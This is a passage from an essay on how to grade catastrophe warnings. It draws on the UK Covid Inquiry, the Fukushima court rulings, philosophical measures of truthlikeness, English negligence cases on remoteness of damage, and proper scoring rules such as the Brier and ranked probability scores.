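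Seismologists have tried to avoid choosing a rival by making all the forecasters bet against one another. Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is generally biased, in a direction that depends on who takes part. A more workable rule is to compare the warner with the strongest sceptic who had published before the event, and to report the base rate as well. If the warner beats the base rate but only ties with the sceptic, both knew something about the danger.

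## Credit for preparations that would have helped

On a fifth view, an error matters only as much as it misdirects preparation. Mistakes about date, size and form hardly count if the measures a warning called for would have worked against what happened. A warning that was close in other ways still earns little credit if those measures would have been useless, as when a forecaster is more accurate than every rival but sends people to strengthen the wrong embankment.

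One way to put a number on this is to compare three death tolls: *H* with no preparation, *W* if people had carried out the warning's measures in full, and *B* with the best preparation that was feasible at the time. The credit is

(*H* − *W*) ÷ (*H* − *B*).

The flood at Fenmoor killed 60 people. Suppose the best feasible preparation would have reduced that to 10, saving 50. If the engineer had told the operator to keep the reservoir half empty, and this would have reduced the deaths to 15, the credit is 45 ÷ 50, or 0.90. Advice to install sirens in Lowbridge gets 0, because the water went the other way and the sirens would have saved nobody. If the engineer had urged the people of Lowbridge to move to the next valley, and 90 people would then have died there instead of 60, the credit is −30 ÷ 50, or −0.60.

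The formula leaves out what the measures cost and whether anyone took them. It covers only how well they fitted the event.

### The wrong pandemic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, July 2024), concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Since 2005 officials had consistently ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency the country faced. In 2018 they told the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, that a flu pandemic had about a 3 percent chance of happening each year and could kill 750,000 people in a reasonable worst case.

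The 2019 national risk assessment also included a scenario for a new infectious disease other than flu. The health department based it on SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003.

| | Flu scenario | New-disease scenario | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Influenza | Modelled on SARS, a coronavirus | A coronavirus |
| Deaths in the UK | 820,000 | 200 | Over 225,000 by June 2023 |
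| Response | Treat the sick and manage the deaths | Trace contacts and stop the outbreak | Lockdowns, mass testing and contact tracing |

The flu scenario had the wrong virus, but its death toll was within a factor of four of the real one. This comparison is rough because the scenario assumed no countermeasures, while the real deaths occurred despite lockdowns. The death toll in the new-disease scenario was too low by a factor of more than 1,100, although the scenario had the right family of virus. COVID-19 required the methods of the new-disease plan at the scale of the flu plan, and Hallett found that nobody had prepared for that combination.

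Officials had believed that a country ready for flu was "ready for anything". Some of their work did carry over. Protective equipment was the right kind of preparation because it works against many respiratory viruses, but the arrangements for supplying it were poor. Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior official, told the Inquiry that equipment never ran out nationally, although some places ran short. Hancock described difficulties in getting the stockpile out quickly. The Inquiry's later report on procurement called it "a major failure in planning" to expect pharmacists to buy their own equipment (Krol 2026, *Pharmacists having to procure their own pandemic PPE*).

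Advice on hand-washing, covering coughs and staying at home when ill also suited both flu and Covid-19. Plans for managing a large number of deaths did too. The emergency bill that officials had drafted for a flu pandemic became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020.

Flu vaccines and antivirals, however, do nothing against a coronavirus. The government's 2011 pandemic strategy also called for encouraging healthy people to carry on with their normal lives as far as possible, but in March 2020 ministers ordered them to stay at home.

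The largest gap was in measures that the flu planners had never developed. Britain could test and trace contacts for a few hundred cases of a dangerous new disease, and its four new treatment centres for airborne infections had eight beds between them. It had no system for mass testing or tracing and no plan for quarantining thousands of people. The health department had begun to study how East Asian countries used quarantine, but by September 2016 it had paused that work to save staff time.

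These gaps may not have come from expecting the wrong virus. Hancock told the Inquiry that choosing flu was a much smaller error than the plan's "flawed doctrine" that nobody could stop a pandemic from spreading. Under the 2011 strategy, planners aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, agreed that officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but he thought it was also sensible to plan for what to do if everything else failed.

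Hancock had been responsible for the strategy since 2018, so he had a reason to blame the doctrine he inherited. But other evidence supports him. In October 2016, more than 950 people rehearsed for a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. At a meeting the following February, ministers agreed that officials should consider keeping non-essential workers at home and look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. Both ideas would have been useful in 2020, but officials left them out of their April 2017 work plan. Since the warning about flu led to both ideas, it deserves more credit than the plan officials based on it.

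### Fukushima and the 15.7-metre wave

In 2002 a Japanese government earthquake research unit estimated a 20 percent chance of a tsunami-generating magnitude 8 earthquake within 30 years along the Japan Trench, in the Pacific off the country's north-east coast, according to The Japan Times' *Government, Tepco ordered to pay ¥500 million in damages for Fukushima disaster* (2017). In 2008 a subsidiary of Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, used this assessment to calculate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the plant, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

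TEPCO had not built defences against a wave that high when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. The tsunami disabled the plant's emergency generators, and the reactors overheated. *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026) reports that some 470,000 people had to leave their homes and more than 20,000 still cannot return.

This warning would score well under most grading methods. The earthquake came nine years into a 30-year window, along the trench the assessment had named, and the flood around the damaged reactors reached about 15 metres. The main error was the earthquake's size. It had a magnitude of 9.0 and released about 32 times as much energy as a magnitude 8.

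The grade for preparation depends on whether defences based on the 2008 estimate would have saved the plant. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court considered this question in four lawsuits by evacuees, who numbered about 3,660 according to The Nation Thailand's *Japan’s government not liable for damages to refugees over Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2022). The evacuees argued that the government should have ordered TEPCO to act on the assessment. The court ruled that the state was not liable. Three of the four judges held that a similar accident might have happened even if TEPCO had prepared for the predicted tsunami, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Top court unfairly denies state responsibility for damages* (2022).

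The majority assumed that TEPCO would have built a sea wall designed for the calculated wave. The government and TEPCO had pointed out that the real tsunami differed from the estimates in scale and direction. A wall placed to stop one wave can let through another of about the same height that comes from a different direction.

The fourth judge, Mamoru Miura, dissented. He thought the government should have required more than a wall, and that watertight buildings for vital equipment would probably have prevented the accident. Watertight doors keep water out whichever direction it comes from, so the error about the wave would have mattered much less. Some experts also criticised the court for clearing the government without examining the major issues (Stars and Stripes, 2022).

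Other courts have since reached conflicting decisions. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen, holding that they could have prevented the Fukushima disaster by taking the scientific data more seriously (Yamaguchi, 2022, *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*). A higher court later overturned that award (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*).

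Claims against the state have fared badly. The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) describes a series of decisions in line with the Supreme Court's. 张 reports that the Osaka District Court held in September 2026 that regulating TEPCO would hardly have prevented the accident. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that in October the Tokyo District Court ordered TEPCO to pay 212 people a total of more than 63 million yen but again rejected the claim against the state.

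These later rulings add less evidence than one might expect from their number. One of the Osaka plaintiffs complained that courts now simply follow the 2022 precedent. Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant pay for damage even if it was not at fault, so the awards against TEPCO don't settle the matter either. Several of the cases also depended on whether anyone could have foreseen the tsunami, which is a separate legal question.

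### Broad and tailored measures

The more closely people tailor their measures to the form of danger they expect, the more harm an error about that form does. Such an error does little harm if the measures work against many forms of the danger.

| Danger | Tailored measure | Broad measure |
|---|---|---|
| Flood at Fenmoor | Strengthen the main embankment | Lower the reservoir |
| Pandemic | Stockpile flu vaccine | Build laboratories that can test for new viruses |
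| Tsunami at Fukushima | Build a wall for one calculated wave | Make the buildings watertight |

Suppose a danger could take any of 20 forms, a warning names the wrong one, and the other 19 are equally likely. If the recommended measure works against 15 of the 20, including the one named, it has a 14 in 19 chance, or 74 percent, of also working against the form that occurs. If it works against only two, including the one named, the chance is 1 in 19, or about 5 percent.

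A warning can therefore be specific about the danger and still earn credit when the details are wrong. In 2003 Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service, cautioned against assuming that SARS was unlikely to return or that another outbreak would be controllable. SARS never caused another epidemic. But Mortimer had asked for more local laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds, which Britain badly needed when a related virus arrived 17 years later. He earns nothing under strict scoring for a second SARS epidemic, but nearly full marks for preparation. Most of what he asked for would be just as useful against an engineered germ.

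South Korea offers some evidence that such measures also help against other diseases. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015, it added hospital beds and set up a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it used them to find and isolate people with COVID-19. Taiwan made similar use of what it had learned from SARS. The evidence from both is limited because these countries differ from Britain in many other ways, including their border controls.

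Preparations that would help against many kinds of disaster can still be too small. Britain's contact tracers and isolation beds were the right kind of preparation for COVID-19, but the country had far too few of them and couldn't quickly add more. Some protections, such as vaccines, can't be made broad because they have to match a particular virus.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat until 2020, told the Inquiry that the secretariat had too few staff to plan for several kinds of pandemic. Broad measures partly avoid this problem. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, told the Inquiry that nobody could have a specific response ready for every eventuality, but some general capabilities were important in all of them.

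### The same prediction with different advice

Critics can object that this method doesn't grade the prediction. The three versions of the Fenmoor warning scored 0.90, 0 and −0.60, although the engineer said the same thing about the dam each time. Someone who wrongly expected an earthquake to break the dam but advised lowering the reservoir would also get 0.90, despite understanding less about the dam than the engineer who recommended sirens.

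A grader could ignore the author's advice and consider what a competent planner would have done after reading the warning. Identical predictions would then get identical grades. The grader could also assess a warning like the 2002 earthquake assessment, which gave a probability and a magnitude but left others to work out the defences. But competent planners disagree. British officials responded to a warning about flu by preparing for mass deaths, when they could have prepared for mass testing. The Japanese judges disagreed about whether a sensible regulator would have required only a wall.

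It seems better to grade the prediction and the advice separately. The engineer who recommends sirens also claims that they will save lives. The flood shows that this second claim is false, but it doesn't affect the claim about seepage.

The grade for advice also needs a baseline. Suppose someone warned in 2019 of an asteroid strike and told every household to store two weeks of food. The advice would have been useful in the lockdown of 2020, but governments already recommended emergency supplies. If *H* is the harm that would have occurred with ordinary precautions, rather than with none, this person gets no credit for repeating that recommendation.

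### What would have happened otherwise

The other objection is that the grade depends on events that never happened. At most one of the formula's three tolls can be real, so the grader has to estimate the others. The judges in the Supreme Court case had years of evidence about one power station and still disagreed about whether it could have survived.

The effect of preparations is harder to judge for a whole country. The British government virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy when COVID-19 arrived, so nobody knows how many people would have died under it. Hallett concluded that Britain would have been far better prepared if officials had acted on the lessons of past exercises, but that is not an estimate of lives saved. Vallance told the Inquiry that it is difficult to isolate the effect of any single public health measure because so much else changes at the same time. The epidemiologist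 John Edmunds regretted that scientists had attempted so few randomised trials of such measures during the pandemic.

A grader can use a probability to express doubt about whether a wall would have held. A court must decide for one side, and that doubt counts against the people suing. Suppose a grader estimates that a wall alone would have had a 30 percent chance of saving the Fukushima plant, and a wall plus watertight buildings an 80 percent chance. If success means preventing all the avoidable harm and failure means preventing none, the warning's expected credit is 0.30 for the wall alone and 0.80 for the wall plus watertight buildings. People who dispute both figures may still agree on which is higher.

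Some of these judgments are much more certain than others. A laboratory can show that a flu drug doesn't work against a coronavirus, so a grader can confidently give no credit for stockpiling it, but nobody can test how 2020 would have gone with ten times as many contact tracers. The highest grades for preparation will often be the hardest to confirm, because they tend to go to broad measures like contact tracing, which usually work through a whole society.

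## How broadly a danger may be described

A sympathetic grader can reduce almost any warning about a machine to "technology will cause harm," which comes true every day. A grader who insists on every detail will find that hardly any warning has come true. The five ways of grading first differ on how broadly a warning may be described. A strict grader has to use the warner's own words. Someone grading by parts can raise the mark for mechanism by describing the mechanism loosely. When a warning is graded against a rival view, describing it loosely earns it no credit.

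### Measuring closeness to the truth

Philosophers call a statement's closeness to the whole truth its truthlikeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates it with the number of planets, which is eight. "There are nine planets" is false, but it is much closer to the truth than "there are nine billion". It is arguably also closer than the true statement that the number is either less than or greater than nine, which rules out almost nothing. If so, a specific warning that proves false can be better than a true one that is too vague to rule much out.

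Popper made the first serious attempt to define when one theory is closer to the truth than another. He proposed that theory A is closer than theory B if A implies every true statement that B implies, implies no false statement that B doesn't, and does better than B on at least one of these counts.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that this definition never ranks one false theory above another. For example, the warning that the main embankment at Fenmoor will fail by the end of 2020 is false. Adding the true claim that seepage will breach the reservoir in 2023 ought to improve it. But the longer warning also implies that both things will happen, which is a falsehood the shorter warning did not imply. Any new truth added to a false theory combines with one of its falsehoods to produce another falsehood.

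Removing a falsehood doesn't help either. Call the removed falsehood F, and let G be a falsehood that remains. In standard logic, "if G, then F" is true because G is false. The old theory implied this statement. The new one can't, because together with G the statement would imply F, so removing F also removes a truth.

If we judged a theory's closeness to the truth only by the true statements it implies, as Popper was tempted to do, adding any claim to a false theory would bring it closer to the truth. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would count as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets", and forecasters could improve a failed warning by adding claims to it.

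Later philosophers stopped treating everything a theory implies as equally important. Some count only relevant implications, such as the simplest statements that follow from the theory. Others measure how closely each possible state of the world resembles the real one. In Tichý's toy example, the weather is hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, giving eight possible states. If the actual weather is hot, rainy and windy, a cold, rainy and windy day is at a distance of 1 from the truth, and a cold, dry and still day is at a distance of 3.

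A forecast that leaves something open covers several possible states. Tichý scored such a forecast by the average distance of those states from the actual one. Ilkka Niiniluoto instead averaged the sum of the distances with the distance of the closest state, which penalizes vague forecasts more heavily. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Forecast | True? | Tichý's measure | Niiniluoto's measure |
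|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Hot, rainy and still | No | 1 | 1 |
| Hot | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Hot or cold | Yes | 1.5 | 6 |
| Cold and dry | No | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Cold, dry and still | No | 3 | 3 |

(The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints 1.3 as the average for "hot", but the four distances are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.)

Both measures rank the false forecast "hot, rainy and still" above the empty truth "hot or cold". Adding "still" to the forecast "cold and dry" introduces a third mistake. This makes the forecast worse on Tichý's measure but better on Niiniluoto's, where the extra detail outweighs the extra error. Niiniluoto's measure even ranks "hot or cold" below the forecast that is wrong about everything. That seems too harsh, but Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner, who criticize the whole approach, see no objective way to choose between such measures.

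In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie allows one feature, such as temperature, to count double, which brings back the problem of choosing weights. Oddie also argues that a basic principle of truthlikeness conflicts with standard ways of scoring probabilities, but Mărginean (2026) defends a unified approach in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*.

### Miller's reversal

All of these measures depend on counting errors, and Miller showed that the count depends on vocabulary. He invented the word "Minnesotan" for weather that is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" for weather that is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the new vocabulary can describe all the same weather.

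| | In ordinary words | Errors | In Miller's words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Hot, rainy, windy | – | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | – |
| Theory A | Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Theory B | Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Theory C | Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Theory A is the best of the three when stated in ordinary words and the worst when stated in Miller's. Logic alone can't settle which vocabulary is the natural one. "Minnesotan" seems like an artificial compound to an English speaker, but someone who grew up speaking Miller's language could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan" and call that the artificial word.

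Tichý replied that the two vocabularies don't express the same propositions. In ordinary words, theory A is close to the truth because it differs in one feature, but in Miller's words it is as far from the truth as possible. Tichý thought that how near a possibility is to others is part of what makes it that possibility. This avoids the contradiction, but anyone grading warnings might then be unable to compare two forecasters who think in different terms.

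A more useful reply is that some vocabularies match real divisions in nature. Critics answer that nobody can estimate truthlikeness without already knowing where those divisions are. But there can be evidence about that too, for instance about which features take part in cause and effect.

Miller's trick also works on warnings. The flood at Fenmoor came from seepage, hit the next valley and happened after 2020. Suppose one person had warned of an earthquake that would flood the next valley after 2020, and another had warned of an earthquake that would flood Lowbridge by the end of 2020. The first made one error and the second made three. These counts swap if we replace the questions about place and date with whether "seepage is the cause if and only if the water hits Lowbridge" and whether "seepage is the cause if and only if the flood comes by the end of 2020". Both statements are false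 of the real flood. The first warning implies that both are true, so it now has three errors. The second implies that both are false, so its only error is the earthquake.

Here the reply about real causes works well. Inspectors can measure seepage, operators can reduce it by lowering the water, and seepage destroys other earth dams in the same way. The only way to measure or repair "seepage if and only if Lowbridge" is to deal with the seepage or the route of the water separately. A grader can therefore reject the new questions without considering which warning benefits.

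Looking for real causes doesn't tell a grader how broadly to describe a danger, because real categories seem to exist at several levels. Influenza is a real category, and so are respiratory viruses. A doctor choosing an antiviral needs the narrower category, while a hospital buying masks can use the broader one. "Neglected infrastructure" is a more doubtful category, because a rusting bridge and a leaking dam fail through different processes, though a cut in the maintenance budget could cause both failures.

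### How judges name the kind of harm

Judges also have to decide how broadly to describe a danger when someone's carelessness causes harm that nobody quite expected. Under the English law of negligence, careless people must pay for damage only if a reasonable person would have foreseen damage of that kind. If so, they must pay even if the exact way it happened was unforeseeable or the damage was worse than expected. This seems very similar to a rule for deciding whether a warning was right in kind, and judges have tested it on real accidents for over sixty years.

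The leading case is *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), usually called The Wagon Mound. The defendants carelessly let furnace oil escape into Sydney Harbour. The oil congealed on a dock's slipways and interfered with their use. It also caught fire and damaged the dock. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. A 1921 rule had made careless people pay for all the direct results of their actions, foreseeable or not. The Privy Council, the London court that heard the appeal from Australia, abandoned that rule. It treated fire as a separate kind of damage, so the fouling of the slipways did not make the defendants liable for the fire, and the dock owners' negligence claim failed.

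Two years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case that English courts follow. In 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys aged eight and ten went into the tent. The younger tripped over a lamp, which fell down the hole. Paraffin escaped, turned to vapour and exploded, sending flames about 30 feet into the air. The boy fell in and was severely burned.

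The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, so the Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim. One judge, Lord Sorn, said that the explosion "differed in kind" from anything foreseeable. All five judges in the House of Lords disagreed, because anyone could foresee that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might be burned. Lord Guest called an explosion just one way of being burned. Lord Jenkins pointed out that on the Scottish courts' narrower view, a boy would win his case if he set his clothes alight with the lamp but not if it exploded in his face.

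In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (decided in November 1963, reported in 1964), the Court of Appeal took the narrower view of a rather similar accident. A workman knocked an asbestos cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide at 800°C. Nobody was alarmed, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. Above 500°C the cover gave off water, which turned to steam. The industry had used such covers for more than 20 years without anyone knowing this could happen.

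Everyone knew that a falling object might splash hot liquid on people within about a foot of the bath. The injured man's lawyer argued that the eruption was a bigger version of the same danger, since either would burn people with the same liquid. The court refused to call it a "magnified splash". Lord Pearce, who also sat in this case, had described the Edinburgh explosion as "a variant of the foreseeable" but thought it quite unrealistic to describe the eruption that way. Lawyers found the two decisions hard to reconcile, and a student note about them was called *A Reconciliation Problem in Remoteness*.

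Judges also disagreed over how broadly to describe the danger posed by a rotten boat. The London Borough of Sutton had left the boat on council land beside a block of flats for at least two years. Two teenage boys spent about six weeks repairing it, using a car jack and wood to raise the front about two and a half feet. In April 1990 it fell on one of them, 14-year-old Jolley, and left him paraplegic. The trial judge held that the council should have foreseen that children would "meddle with the boat at risk of some physical injury", and awarded him £621,710.

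The Court of Appeal overturned that award in *Jolley, R (on the application of) v London Borough Of Sutton* (1998). Lord Woolf accepted that children might play on the boat and fall through a rotten plank, but he thought working underneath a propped-up boat was very different from normal play. The House of Lords sided with the trial judge in May 2000. According to the case summary *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council*, the Lords reasoned that children are ingenious at mischief and that the council should have removed the boat whether or not it was dangerous.

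| Case | Broader description | Narrower description | Which prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wagon Mound | Damage from spilled oil | Damage by fire | Narrower |
| Hughes | Burns from a lamp | Burns from an exploding lamp | Broader |
| Doughty | Burns from liquid thrown out of the bath | Burns from a chemical eruption | Narrower |
| Jolley | Injury while meddling with a boat | Crushing by a boat the boys had propped up | Broader |

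The judges in these cases mostly agreed about what had happened, and the result depended on how they described it. *Chapter 8 Outline answers to essay questions*, a study guide from Oxford University Press, suggests that policy concerns may influence how broadly judges describe the damage. The Privy Council had hoped in 1961 to simplify the law, but *Remoteness of Damage in Negligence* (1999), a commentary on the boat case, says that this hope "failed dismally". According to the student summary *Jolley v Sutton*, Lord Steyn, a judge in the final appeal, wrote that questions of manner and extent require "an intense focus on the circumstances of each case".

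The decisions do follow a pattern, though. The judges tended to hold defendants liable when a known process caused harm in a surprising way, but not when the process itself was a new discovery. Lord Reid's phrase in Hughes, "a known source of danger", describes the distinction. People knew that lamps burn children and that rotten boats injure them, but not that furnace oil would burn on water or that the covers would produce steam. This explains the decisions better than asking whether the same precaution would have prevented both the expected harm and the actual one. That test fits the boat case, because removing the boat would have protected children from both loose planks and being crushed. It does not fit the oil case, because keeping the oil on board would have prevented both the fouling and the fire, and the dock's owners still lost.

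The Fenmoor engineer was right in kind by that standard too, because seepage was the known source of danger and only the embankment was unexpected.

Graders can't copy the rest of the law. Judges can ignore the extent of the damage when deciding liability because compensation later depends on it. Grading a warning has no such later step, so if graders ignored extent, a famine that killed a thousand people would vindicate Ehrlich's forecast of hundreds of millions of deaths. Graders therefore need to mark scale separately. Judges also consider what a careless person *should* have foreseen, while a warner earns credit only for what he or she said.

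### Choosing the level

It is safest to judge a warning by wording the warner fixed before the event, because wording chosen afterwards can be shaped by hindsight. As the Privy Council put it in The Wagon Mound, "After the event even a fool is wise." Ideally, a warner lists in advance some events that would count and some that would not. Rees came close by betting on "bioterror or bioerror", which includes a laboratory accident but not a virus that spread naturally from animals. Even wording fixed in advance can be so broad that it is bound to come true.

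Old warnings rarely include such a list, and their wording often supports several readings. A grader can then look at how general the warner's argument was, for example by changing a detail and checking whether the argument still works. If the Fenmoor engineer had found that the operator had built every embankment from the same poorly packed soil, the argument would apply equally to the side embankment, and naming the main one would be a detail. If the only evidence was a damp patch on the main embankment, the argument would not apply to the side one, and the warning's match with the 2023 flood would look more like luck.

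The same test can make a description narrower. If an army caused a famine by blockading a well-stocked country, it would not fit Ehrlich's argument that population would outgrow the food supply, however many people starved. Counting that famine as a success under the label "mass hunger" would ignore the reasoning that made the forecast worth grading.

A warning may still rest on an argument that nobody disputed, so the grader should also find the level of description at which rivals would have disagreed. The probabilities already calculated for Fenmoor show why. The figures below use the more generous reading, in which the engineer would have given another embankment a 20 percent chance of failing within three years if the main one held.

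| What happens by the end of 2023 | Engineer | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seepage destroys a dam somewhere in the world | 99 percent | 99 percent | 1 |
| Seepage breaches some embankment at Fenmoor | 76 percent | 2.6 percent | 29 |
| The main embankment holds through 2020, then seepage breaches another | 6 percent | 0.6 percent | 10 |

The broadest description gets no credit because both sides accepted it. The middle one gets the most, partly because it omits the engineer's failed prediction about the main embankment, which the last row includes. A grader who picks the middle row only because it has the highest ratio is using hindsight again.

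Evidence of what people were arguing about before the flood could justify the middle row. If the rival was the engineer who blamed the damp patches on rain, the two disagreed about whether seepage threatened Fenmoor at all, and the flood showed that the first engineer was right. If the rival had agreed about the seepage but expected the side embankment to fail first, they would have disagreed about which embankment was weaker, and the first engineer would have been wrong.

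## Whether partial credit can be exploited

A forecaster who knows how a grader awards partial credit can word a warning to earn more of it. A forecaster can also argue for partial credit after a warning has failed.

Suppose the operator of Fenmoor Dam repairs the main embankment in 2024 and asks an engineer to name the decade in which seepage will breach it. The engineer suspects that the builders botched the repair. If they did, the embankment will probably fail in the 2020s, and if they didn't, it should last until the 2040s. The engineer puts the probability of a breach at 40 percent for the 2020s, 20 percent for the 2030s and 40 percent for the 2040s. A grader will give full credit for the right decade and half credit for a neighbouring one.

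| Decade named | Chance of full credit | Chance of half credit | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020s | 40 percent | 20 percent | 0.5 |
| 2030s | 20 percent | 80 percent | 0.6 |
| 2040s | 40 percent | 20 percent | 0.5 |

The engineer gets the most expected credit by naming the 2030s, which they consider the least likely decade for a breach. People in Lowbridge who trusted the forecast would expect several safe years, although the engineer sees a 40 percent chance of a breach before 2030.

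The grader could remove the temptation in this example by giving a neighbouring decade less than a third of full credit. The engineer would then expect a higher score from naming the 2020s or 2040s than from naming the 2030s. But that threshold depends on the engineer's beliefs, which the grader doesn't know. For an engineer who gives the three decades probabilities of 34, 32 and 34 percent, the threshold is about 6 percent of full credit, so almost any credit for a neighbouring decade gives the least likely decade the highest expected score.

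Some forecasters name a single date in good faith, to mean the middle of their range. Readers can't tell whether a date is meant this way unless the forecaster explains, as the *AI 2027* team later did.

### Scores that reward honesty

The usual remedy is to ask for probabilities and grade them with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to score best by stating the probabilities they believe. The rule is strictly proper if they expect every other answer to score worse.

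The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose the engineer believes there is a 40 percent chance of a breach before 2030 and states a probability of *q*. The expected score is

0.4(1 − *q*)² + 0.6*q*².

The expected score is smallest, at 0.24, when the forecast *q* is 0.4. Saying 50 percent raises it to 0.25, and saying zero raises it to 0.40. If the grader used the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the expected score would be 0.4 + 0.2*q*, which is smallest when *q* is zero. An engineer who honestly said 40 percent would then expect 0.48, while one who declared the embankment perfectly safe would expect 0.40.

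Tetlock grades forecasts on a probability scale for a related reason. "Being right or wrong is a matter of degree," he says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. But the Brier score measures how confident a forecaster was in each outcome, not how close a wrong date was. If a forecast covers three decades, the grader squares the gap between the probability and the outcome for each decade, then adds the squares. If the breach comes in the 2020s, an engineer who was certain of the 2030s and one who was certain of the 2040s both score 2, the worst possible score.

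The ranked probability score separates them. According to Douven's *Scoring in Context*, Epstein proposed it in 1969 and Murphy proved it strictly proper the same year. Instead of asking in which decade the breach will come, the grader asks whether it will come by the end of the 2020s and whether it will come by the end of the 2030s. The score is the average of the Brier scores on those yes-or-no questions. The figures below assume that the breach comes in the 2020s.

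| Forecast for 2020s, 2030s and 2040s | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0 and 0 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 40, 20 and 40 percent | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 0, 100 and 0 percent | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 and 100 percent | 2 | 1 |

Forecasters get the best expected score on each yes-or-no question by stating their true beliefs, so doing so also gives them the best expected average. For engineers who put everything on one decade, this scoring is equivalent to the half-credit scheme, with penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1 in place of credits of 1, 0.5 and 0. But engineers can now improve their expected score by stating what they really believe. The one who was tempted to name the 2030s expects a penalty of 0.40 for being certain of that decade and 0.24 for stating 40, 20 and 40 percent.

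Other ways of crediting nearness can bring back the temptation to misstate one's beliefs. In Douven's example, a lecturer named David gives a student a 10 percent chance of an A, 50 percent of a B and 40 percent of a C. A natural-looking score multiplies the squared error for each grade by a weight that grows with that grade's distance from the true one. Under one version, David expects a penalty of 0.123 if he reports his beliefs, but only 0.118 if he reports 14.6, 54.8 and 30.6 percent. If he adopted those figures as his beliefs and repeated the exercise until nothing changed, he would end up with 83 percent on a B and 8 percent on each of the others. Two colleagues who started from different beliefs would reach the same figures, so all three are drawn to the middle grade, as the engineer was to the 2030s. Douven proves that every score of this type is improper.

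### Why form is harder

Dates and death tolls have a natural order, but forms of catastrophe usually don't. Douven shows why this matters with an example in which David and his colleagues Emma and Frank predict which grade a student will get and whether Ashley, Bertrand or Charlotte will become president of their university. Each person's probabilities are the same for both questions, and the third outcome happens in both cases.

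| Forecaster | A or Ashley | B or Bertrand | C or Charlotte | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 10 percent | 50 percent | 40 percent | 0.62 | 0.185 |
| Emma | 50 percent | 10 percent | 40 percent | 0.62 | 0.305 |
| Frank | 30 percent | 30 percent | 40 percent | 0.54 | 0.225 |

(Douven divides the Brier scores by three, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

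The last column makes sense for the grades, because David put more on a B, which is close to a C, while Emma put more on an A. It doesn't make sense for the election, where listing Bertrand before Ashley would swap David's and Emma's scores. Whoever writes the list can therefore choose which of the two does better. The logarithmic score avoids this by using only the probability given to the outcome that occurred, which was 40 percent for all three. Likelihood ratios also give a view no credit for how it spread the rest of its probability.

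A grader could order Fenmoor's embankments by their position around the shore, their age, or the number of people living below them, and the main embankment would have different neighbours in each order. A grader who wants to give more credit to warnings that were closer in form has to fix an order, or a set of distances, before the event. Otherwise it is safer to give every wrong form the same credit.

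### A conflict between closeness and honesty

Oddie argues that giving credit for closeness to the truth conflicts with proper scoring, even when everyone agrees on the distances between outcomes. The argument relies on the plausible-sounding principle that, if a forecaster has spread all their probability over several false outcomes, moving all of it to the one closest to the truth should never make the forecast less accurate.

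Oddie tests this on weather that is either hot or cold and either rainy or dry. The truth is hot and rainy. One forecaster gives a third each to the three false possibilities, and another is certain that it will be hot and dry. Hot and dry contains only one mistake, so on Oddie's principle the second forecast is at least as accurate as the first. But the average Brier score over all 15 statements that can be made about this weather, from "hot and dry" to "hot or rainy", is 0.53 for the certain forecaster and 0.36 for the one who hedged. (Oddie prints 0.35, but 5.33 ÷ 15 rounds to 0.36.) Lower scores are better, so the Brier score favors the hedged forecast, which violates the principle.

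The proof extends this to a large family of scores. Oddie assumes that giving a true statement a higher probability always improves the score, and that 70 percent confidence in a truth is exactly as accurate as 30 percent confidence in a falsehood. The proof also requires a worst possible score, which we can call 1, and a total that is a weighted sum of the scores for separate statements. The weights can differ between statements and can depend on what is true.

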